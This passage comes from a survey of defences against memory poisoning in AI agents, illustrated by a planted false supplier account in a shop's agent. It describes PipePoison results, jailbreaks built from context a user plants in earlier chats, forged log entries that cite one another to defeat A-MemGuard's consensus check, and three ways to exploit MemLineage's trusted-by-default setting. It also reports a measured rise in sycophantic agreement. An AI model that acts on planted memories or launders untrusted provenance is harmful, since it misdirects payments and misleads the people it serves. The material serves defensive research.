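| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The only threshold that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action.

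### Basing trust on the source

Singh's solution is to limit an entry's trust by its source. Wording can lower the score but can't raise it above that limit:

trust = the lower of source trust and wording trust

Singh's memory system uses trust to weigh new statements, not to rank entries. For each fact, such as a supplier's account number, it stores the probability of each possible value and updates these probabilities with every new statement. If there are only two possible accounts, a statement with trust r multiplies the odds of the account it names by r/(1 − r).

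Suppose the odds start even and the owner gives the real account four times, with a trust of 0.9. Each statement multiplies the odds in favor of the real account by 9, so they end at 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. If a web page with a trust of 0.5 repeats the false account, the odds don't change, because each repetition multiplies them by 1. At a trust of 0.2, each repetition makes the false account less likely. But at 0.6, each repetition multiplies the false account's odds by 1.5, so 22 repetitions outweigh the owner's four statements.

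Singh's simulations fit this arithmetic. Fifty false statements from a source with a trust of 0.2 never overturned four trusted ones. When the memory kept only the latest value, or judged trust by wording alone, a single false statement overturned them. The protection held when the false statements' source had a trust of up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

Singh supplied the correct trust level for each source, so the simulations didn't test whether a real system could assign trust levels correctly. When the false claim came through a trusted tool and took on the tool's trust level, the attack succeeded every time. The limit also suppressed true corrections. When they came from a source with a trust level of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

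Labeling a memory as untrusted has less effect if the label doesn't change the memory's ranking. Zang and colleagues labeled memories that came from tools as untrusted and had the agent give them less weight when planning. The end-to-end success rate of the PipePoison attack fell from 67–73% to 51–56%. The agent still recalled the planted memories almost as often, so the defense depended on the model not acting on them.

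### Using age and contradictions

An agent can sometimes rank an entry lower without knowing its source. Zang and colleagues also tested PipePoison against age-weighted recall, which lowers the scores of older entries as new ones arrive. After 100 further sessions, the attack still succeeded 57% to 66% of the time when the new memories were on unrelated subjects, and 49% to 59% when they were on related ones. Related memories lowered the success rate more because they competed for the same queries.

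Age weighting offers little protection soon after an attack, when the planted memory is among the newest in the store. It can also help the attacker. If the trust of A, the owner's January entry, fell from 1.0 to 0.6 by April, A would score 1.02, just below D's 1.06. Yet the owner's statement would be no less reliable, and the account number may stay correct for years.

Conflict resolution, which merges contradictory entries, cut PipePoison's success rate to 41–48%. It worked better mainly because the agent recalled the planted memory less often, with retrieval success falling from 86–99% to 56–69%. The attacker in these tests didn't know about any of the defences. An attacker who did could have presented the false claim as a recent change instead of a contradiction.

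D is a false update, which says that the supplier has moved to a new account. A system that keeps the newer of two conflicting entries would keep D, while one that prefers the more trusted source would keep A. Conflict resolution therefore still needs a trust rule to stop a false update.

### Looking for planted texts among the results

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for document retrieval that doesn't need source labels. Attackers often write several versions of the same false claim, so the embeddings of these texts lie close together. TrustRAG divides the retrieved texts into two clusters and removes a cluster whose texts are suspiciously similar. It also measures how many words the texts in a cluster share, to avoid discarding honest texts along with a single planted one.

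In the second stage, the language model writes down what it already knows about the question. It compares this with the remaining texts, removes conflicting or irrelevant ones, and chooses the more reliable source for its answer. Zhou and colleagues tested both stages with Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer:

| Planted share of retrieved texts | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
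|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% (one text) | 73% | 50% | 9% |

Clustering is much weaker against a single planted text because there is no group to find. The second stage makes up for this by using the model's own knowledge. Even when every retrieved text was planted, the full system answered 83% of questions correctly. The model could answer 70% of these questions without retrieving anything.

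*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also found TrustRAG generally effective, but its first stage often removed every retrieved text, even when all of them were harmless. The model can still answer correctly if its training covered the answer, as it often does for general knowledge.

An agent's memory mostly holds facts that the model couldn't have learned in training, such as the supplier's account number. TrustRAG's second stage could therefore compare D only with A. The first stage could also remove useful memories, because legitimate notes about one supplier may naturally be similar.

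### A gate that checks whether a memory fits the task

A memory can be true, come from the user and match the query, yet be inappropriate to use. For example, an agent helping with a work e-mail might recall the user's private medical condition because the memory and the e-mail share some words. In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang and colleagues distinguish relevance from admissibility, which is whether a memory should influence the current request. Their defence, MemGate, is a small neural network placed between the search and the language model.

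An ordinary search first finds a set of candidates. MemGate then looks at the embeddings of the query and each candidate and produces a gate g, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each position in the memory's embedding. It multiplies the embedding by these numbers and calculates the similarity again:

gated similarity = (q · m′) / (|q| × |m′|)

Here m′ is the memory's embedding after this multiplication. For a query (3, 4) and a memory (4, 3), the ordinary similarity is 0.96. If the gate is close to (1, 0), the memory becomes roughly (4, 0) and the similarity falls to 12/(5 × 4) = 0.60. The gate depends on the query, so the same memory can keep its full score for a different request. MemGate then passes the highest-scoring entries to the model.

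The researchers trained MemGate on 1,640 examples written by GPT-4o-mini, each with a query, a suitable memory and an unsuitable one. Training rewarded MemGate for ranking the suitable memory higher relative to the unsuitable one than the original search had, and penalized it for weakening suitable memories.

The attacker in their tests is the agent's own user, who can only talk to the agent and can't edit its memory or instructions. The user first plants innocent-looking context in ordinary conversation, such as a job or a fictional project. Later, the user makes a harmful request that seems to fit this background, and the agent may help because it assumes a legitimate purpose. This is a jailbreak, an attempt to make a model break its safety rules.

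Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless users whose memories influenced the wrong tasks. These are the failure rates for OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini:

| Failure | No memory | Ordinary search | With MemGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with a harmful request | 2.5% | 16.8% | 4.4% |
| Using a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life | Not applicable | 27.0% | 3.5% |
| Agreeing too readily with the user's beliefs | 25.0% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
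| Choosing unsafe tool settings | 48.6% | 62.9% | 54.3% |

MemGate removed most of the jailbreak risk that memory added. It did much less to reduce excessive agreement, which the researchers attribute partly to the model itself. The agent's overall score on a test of conversational memory rose from 38.9 to 40.8, but its score on open-domain questions fell from 22.8 to 16.9. Median search time rose from 1.47 to 1.59 seconds.

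Zhang and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the gate, so the 4.4% success rate applies only to attackers who don't adapt. The planted context came from an existing benchmark and wasn't designed to get past MemGate. The code is public and the gate uses a freely available embedding model, so an attacker could train a similar gate and revise a memory until its gated similarity stayed high, much as researchers have optimised texts for ordinary retrievers.

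The results also provide little evidence about how MemGate handles false facts from outsiders. MemGate receives embeddings but no information about where an entry came from. An agent needs a supplier's bank details to make a payment, so the gate would probably treat D as appropriate.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* describes a filter that does consider the source. A language model checks each recalled entry for relevance, instructions and contradictions. It may keep an instruction from a trusted source but discard the same instruction from elsewhere. It also discards claims it can't verify if they come from untrusted outsiders. This rule should remove D, but it would also remove a true notice from the supplier's website.

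### New sources and compromised ones

Someone has to decide which sources deserve trust. In Karunanidhi's system, trust depends on the channel through which an entry arrived. A program that writes an entry can give it a lower trust level than its own, but never a higher one. This prevents a web page from being labeled as trusted by its own text. But a channel doesn't always identify the author. For example, companies have used links to put promotional text into users' own input boxes.

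A system can also let sources earn trust through their behaviour. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory shared by several agents, each of which starts with a trust of 0.667. In a simulation of 200 operations per agent, those that behaved well reached 0.945. The starting level would be too high for the shop, because if D came from an unknown source, it would score 1.77 and rank above the real account. A lower starting level would keep D out but would also hide honest newcomers, as the influence limiter did with new raters.

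An attacker can also behave well until they are trusted. In another simulation, an agent that behaved normally for 100 operations reached a trust of 0.902. It then began adding contradictory content, and its trust fell to 0.249 by the end of the test. This drop would limit a long campaign, but an attacker needs only one payment to go to the wrong account. At a trust of 0.902, D would score 2.39 and rank first, and the agent's trust would fall only after the system noticed a problem.

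A trusted source can become hostile without any change in its past record. If a criminal takes over the supplier's real e-mail account, a false notice will come from the right address and be trusted because earlier messages from that address were honest. Louck acknowledges that even a system that records sources correctly would label such a message as trusted.

Louck proposes raising the trust of an outside claim only when at least two independent trusted sources, such as a company register and a bank, confirm it. Repeated web pages don't count, however many agree. If the shop used this rule for changes of bank details, a criminal who controlled the supplier's e-mail would still need a second source. A genuine change would also need one, and until that source confirmed it, the agent would have to ask the owner or keep paying the old account.

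## Can a planted memory be recalled without doing harm?

If entry D, the web page's false claim of a new account, gets past every filter and reaches the model, the shop still loses nothing until someone acts on it. Some defences therefore accept that the agent will recall a few planted memories, and try to stop those memories from determining an answer or an action.

### A vote among five texts

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence for document retrieval. In its basic form, the model answers the question from each retrieved text separately, and RobustRAG combines the answers. A planted text can corrupt the answer drawn from it but can't affect how the model reads the other texts.

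For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. It guarantees the result if the winning answer's lead among the honest texts is greater than the number of planted texts. Suppose the shop's agent recalls five texts about the supplier's account, and some honest ones are out of date. In the worst case, all the planted texts vote for the same wrong account:

| Planted texts | Votes from honest texts | Lead among honest texts | Worst-case result |
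|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 for the real account, 1 for an old one | 2 | Real account wins 3 to 2 |
| 2 | 3 for the real account | 3 | Real account wins 3 to 2 |
| 2 | 2 for the real account, 1 for an old one | 1 | Real account loses 2 to 3 |
| 3 | 2 for the real account | 2 | Real account loses 2 to 3 |

The vote also needs several entries that address the question. If only entry A gives the real account, D gives the false one, and the other three concern deliveries, the vote ties 1–1.

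A simple vote doesn't work for free-text answers, because two correct answers may use different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword, then has the model write a final answer using only the common keywords. With ten answers, the researchers' settings kept only keywords that appeared in at least two, so one planted text couldn't introduce a false name by itself. But the threshold fell when fewer texts yielded an answer, and with five answers, a keyword needed to appear in only one.

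Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten retrieved texts, one of them planted. The keyword version, using Mistral 7B, answered 71% of questions about recent news correctly without an attack. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would be correct whatever the attacker wrote, even if the attacker knew the defence. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 15% of questions, compared with 80% without the defence. When five of the ten texts were planted, the researchers could no longer guarantee any correct answers.

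RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. The researchers didn't test questions that require facts from several texts, which are common in an agent's work. Later research has used similar conditions. *PRA-RAG* (2026) proposes another provable way to combine retrieved texts, and its default tests used one planted text in every eight.

### Comparing lines of reasoning

A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence, applies a similar idea to agent memory. As *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes it, the model develops a separate line of reasoning from each recalled memory. A-MemGuard measures how far each line departs from the consensus and removes the memories that produced the outliers. It also stores the faulty reasoning as a "lesson" to help the agent correct similar mistakes later.

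*MEMSAD* (2026) notes that A-MemGuard has no formal guarantee like RobustRAG's, and that its computation per query grows with the number of recalled entries. Its consensus check also needs more than one entry to compare, so when *MemForm* (2026) adapted A-MemGuard for its own tests, the defence had to skip the check whenever there was only one record.

Zang and colleagues found that A-MemGuard reduced PipePoison's end-to-end success rate from 67–73% to 51–57%. Instructing the agent in its system prompt to distrust recalled memories worked almost as well, reducing the rate to 53–61%. The attacker hadn't prepared for either defence. A-MemGuard may have struggled because the agent recalled only five entries, few of which may have concerned the fact the attacker had altered.

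An attacker can also create the consensus. Karamchandani and colleagues report that they defeated A-MemGuard with forged log entries that cite one another and can outnumber the genuine ones.

### A label the model reads and a rule the system enforces

A different approach limits what a memory can do according to its source. The simplest version labels each memory with its source, such as "from a web page", and leaves the model to decide how to treat it. In Zang and colleagues' tests, PipePoison still succeeded 51% to 56% of the time against these labels.

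An enforced rule can block an action the model has chosen. Suppose persuasive wording in D leads the model to ignore the label and call the payment tool to pay the false account. Software outside the model checks where the account number came from, regardless of D's wording, and refuses the payment.

The rule works only if the agent keeps the label when it rewrites the memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that even an accurate memory can gain authority that its source never had. For example, the agent might correctly note that a web page lists a new account, then later treat its own note as permission to pay that account.

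### How a label passes through summaries

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a memory system that records what each entry came from. Every entry has a digital signature from its writer, a trust level, and links to its "parents", the texts in the model's context when it wrote the entry. The levels run from 0 for trusted material to 3 for outside material. Each link has a weight from 0 to 1 that estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry. The system then calculates:

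new entry's level = highest level among parents whose link weight is above τ

Suppose τ is 0.3 and the agent writes a note based on the owner's request (level 0, weight 0.8) and the false web page (level 3, weight 0.9). The note gets level 3. If the agent later summarises the note, and the summary's link to the note also has a weight above 0.3, the summary gets level 3 too.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists through any number of rewrites if every link in the chain has a weight above τ. This holds because each step takes the highest level, so a link above τ to an untrusted parent always passes the label on. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will record every link or estimate its weight correctly. When no link is above τ, the system treats the entry as trusted by default.

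The researchers identify three ways to exploit this default:

- The agent saves an entry without recording its untrusted parent.
- The attacker gets the system to underestimate the untrusted parent's influence.
- The agent rewrites the material so many times that a link becomes too weak. If the weights start at 0.9 and fall by 30% at each step, the fifth is 0.22, so the label disappears at τ = 0.3.

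A stricter default would refuse sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent. It would also block some legitimate requests, such as a reminder the owner saved directly, unless the owner confirmed them again. Another option is to count everything in the context as a full-strength parent, which prevents the weights from fading but labels many harmless notes as untrusted.

### What an untrusted memory may support

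MemLineage lets the agent use untrusted memories in ordinary answers. When the agent attempts a sensitive action, such as sending money, the system checks each important detail separately. A trusted bill or a new request from the user can supply a payment's recipient, but an outside note can't. If the model proposes an account from an outside note and a trusted bill contains the right one, the system can substitute the one from the bill.

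Checking each detail of an action preserves more useful work than blocking every action when untrusted text is present. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, the detailed check blocked every value the attacker supplied and let the agent complete nine of the intended actions. The agent completed none when the whole action was blocked.

Most of the tests used scripts instead of live models. In a live test with six banking tasks, Ouyang and Hou configured the agent to trust instructions in tool results. The attacks succeeded on all six tasks without a defence and on none with MemLineage. With substitution, the agent completed four of the user's six tasks, up from two without a defence.

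Louck proposes a stricter system that assigns each entry authority based on its origin when it is saved. Material from the user or a trusted tool can support an action. The agent's own notes can provide information, and outside material can't authorise anything by itself. Anything the agent derives from outside material is still labelled as outside material, however harmless the new wording looks. The same applies when a trusted tool processes outside text, so an attacker can't remove the label by having the tool repeat a claim.

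D could therefore appear in an answer, but it couldn't supply the recipient of a payment unless two independent trusted sources or the user confirmed it. The user's approval works once and covers a particular tool, account and amount, so changing the account afterwards cancels it. An ordinary "yes" in the chat, which was enough in Rehberger's attack on Gemini, wouldn't count as approval.

### What Louck proved and what the proof assumes

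Louck used a program to check all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots, up to two sessions and a requirement for two confirming sources. No outside memory led to a consequential action without that confirmation. The program also found a route to an unauthorised action when the system relied on an entry's content or on links that rewriting could break.

Louck then checked that no single step could turn a safe state into an unsafe one, even starting from states that the small model would never reach. This suggests that the result also holds for larger memories and longer histories. A computer checked each step, but Louck argued by hand that the number of entries and sessions makes no difference. A complete computer-checked proof for systems of any size remains future work.

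The guarantee assumes that the system labels each entry's origin correctly. Software has to assign these labels based on the channel the material arrived through, since models often credit statements to the wrong person when they write memories. Even then, the text that company links put in an assistant's input box would probably have passed for user input. The confirming sources must also be independent. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two independent sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time.

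The system must also identify which memory supplied the account number. This is hard if the model assembles the number from several entries in its context, and Louck acknowledges that the current design doesn't fully solve this.

In tests with correct labels, the rule stopped every attempt to cause a consequential action. It blocked all 1,152 runs of four published attacks, including MemoryGraft, which succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence. It also worked with Mem0, because the software kept the labels in its own record while Mem0 rewrote the text. In the Mem0 tests, attacks succeeded half the time without the rule and never with it, and the rule blocked no legitimate actions.

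These results mainly confirm that the software follows the rule when its assumptions hold. Louck also designed the benchmark and wrote the versions of rival defences used in it. Louck's version of MemLineage's approach failed against 47% of disguised attacks, but by default it trusted entries with no recorded untrusted parent. A stricter default stopped attacks that used summaries, but 74% of attacks that used a trusted tool still succeeded.

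The rule also creates extra work for users. If the supplier's new account is real but only one trusted source can confirm it, the owner has to approve the first payment. Louck didn't measure how often this would happen.

### Looking for poisoning in the agent's behaviour

Some detectors look for behavioural signatures, patterns of action that suggest poisoning. For example, an agent that has been told to leak data may search its memory and then send a message to someone outside the business. But the shop's agent does the same when it looks up a supplier's address and places an order. Checking whether the recipient is outside the business doesn't help much, because most suppliers and customers are too.

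Suppose the agent sends 10,000 messages after searching its memory, and attacks cause 100 of them. A detector that catches all 100 but also flags a quarter of the others would raise 2,575 alarms, of which only about 4% would be real. The detector also needs a record of the memory search. HERMES loads its memory at the start of every session, so there may be no search to record.

Behavioural monitoring would be more useful for prompting investigations than for blocking actions automatically. It may still miss attacks that look like normal work, such as a payment for a real order that goes to the wrong account.

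### Proving that a check took place

Forged reasoning needs a different defence, because the attacker writes the planted entry as if a check were already complete and may give it a false source label. Karamchandani and colleagues built SENTINEL, which first applies lightweight filters for suspicious words, sources and patterns. Its main component, the Reasoning Guard, then scores an entry by combining five signs of forgery in its structure. It doesn't call a language model and adds less than a millisecond to each write.

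SENTINEL reduced the attack's success rate to as low as 0% and flagged none of 326 genuine records. But the Reasoning Guard still evaluates text that the attacker wrote, and the researchers left for future work any tests against an attacker who has full knowledge of the system.

Lin and colleagues describe Proof-of-Execution Memory, a method that doesn't depend on wording. Before the agent skips a check, it looks for a receipt from the trusted software that runs such checks. In the shop's case, a note saying the bank had confirmed the supplier's account would count only if the payment software had a matching receipt. The attacker would then have to forge the receipt or compromise the software. The receipt should also name the exact account, so an old confirmation couldn't justify a payment to a new one.

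### Removing everything that came from a bad entry

An owner who discovers an attack could delete the planted memory, but copies might remain elsewhere. Yang and colleagues traced one planted instruction in Letta to both the agent's core memory and its archive. The copy in core memory was still in the agent's context before session 20, so deleting only the archived copy would have left the attack in place.

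In one Memora run, a planted instruction reached the agent through a link from a harmless fact, even though the instruction wasn't among the 12 facts that the initial search returned. Someone who inspected only those 12 would have missed it.

A full clean-up would follow the recorded links from the planted memory to the entries the agent made from it. These might include a monthly summary, a payment record and a skill for paying suppliers. The system could delete all three or rebuild them from their other sources. It would miss any entry whose link to the planted memory it hadn't recorded. If it treated everything in the agent's context as a source for each new entry, it might also delete useful notes that the planted memory had never influenced.

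Lin and colleagues note that saving each memory's source and version from the start makes later audits and rollback possible. Rollback means restoring an earlier state, such as a backup of the agent's memory from before the attack. The shop would not have to trace every link, but it would lose the legitimate entries saved since the backup. If the backup is too recent, it may also contain D. *ClawMMU* (2026) addresses this by keeping a memory revoked even after the system restores an older checkpoint.

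An attacker could also misuse deletion to remove honest evidence, such as the owner's record of the real account. When someone deletes an entry, MemLineage therefore adds a signed marker and keeps the original in its log, so an investigator can see what was deleted and why. None of this would recover money the agent had already sent.

### False answers that trigger no rule

Enforced rules work best when harm requires a specific action, such as a payment, a changed setting or a message containing private data. They are less effective when the attacker only wants the agent to give a wrong answer or slanted advice. In the PipePoison example, the agent repeats a false party budget, so there is no payment for a rule to block.

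Louck found that answers remained heavily biased under every defence tested, including the origin-based one. That defence deliberately allows untrusted memories in answers but shows where they came from. Blocking them would also block useful information from the web, and an agent could still slant a recommendation by choosing which true facts to mention.

A false answer can also lead to the action the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose the agent can't pay the account in D, but the owner asks for the supplier's latest bank details and gets D's number in reply. The owner could then make the transfer by hand through the bank's website, where the agent's rules don't apply. If the agent says the number came from an unconfirmed web page, the owner at least has a reason to phone the supplier first.
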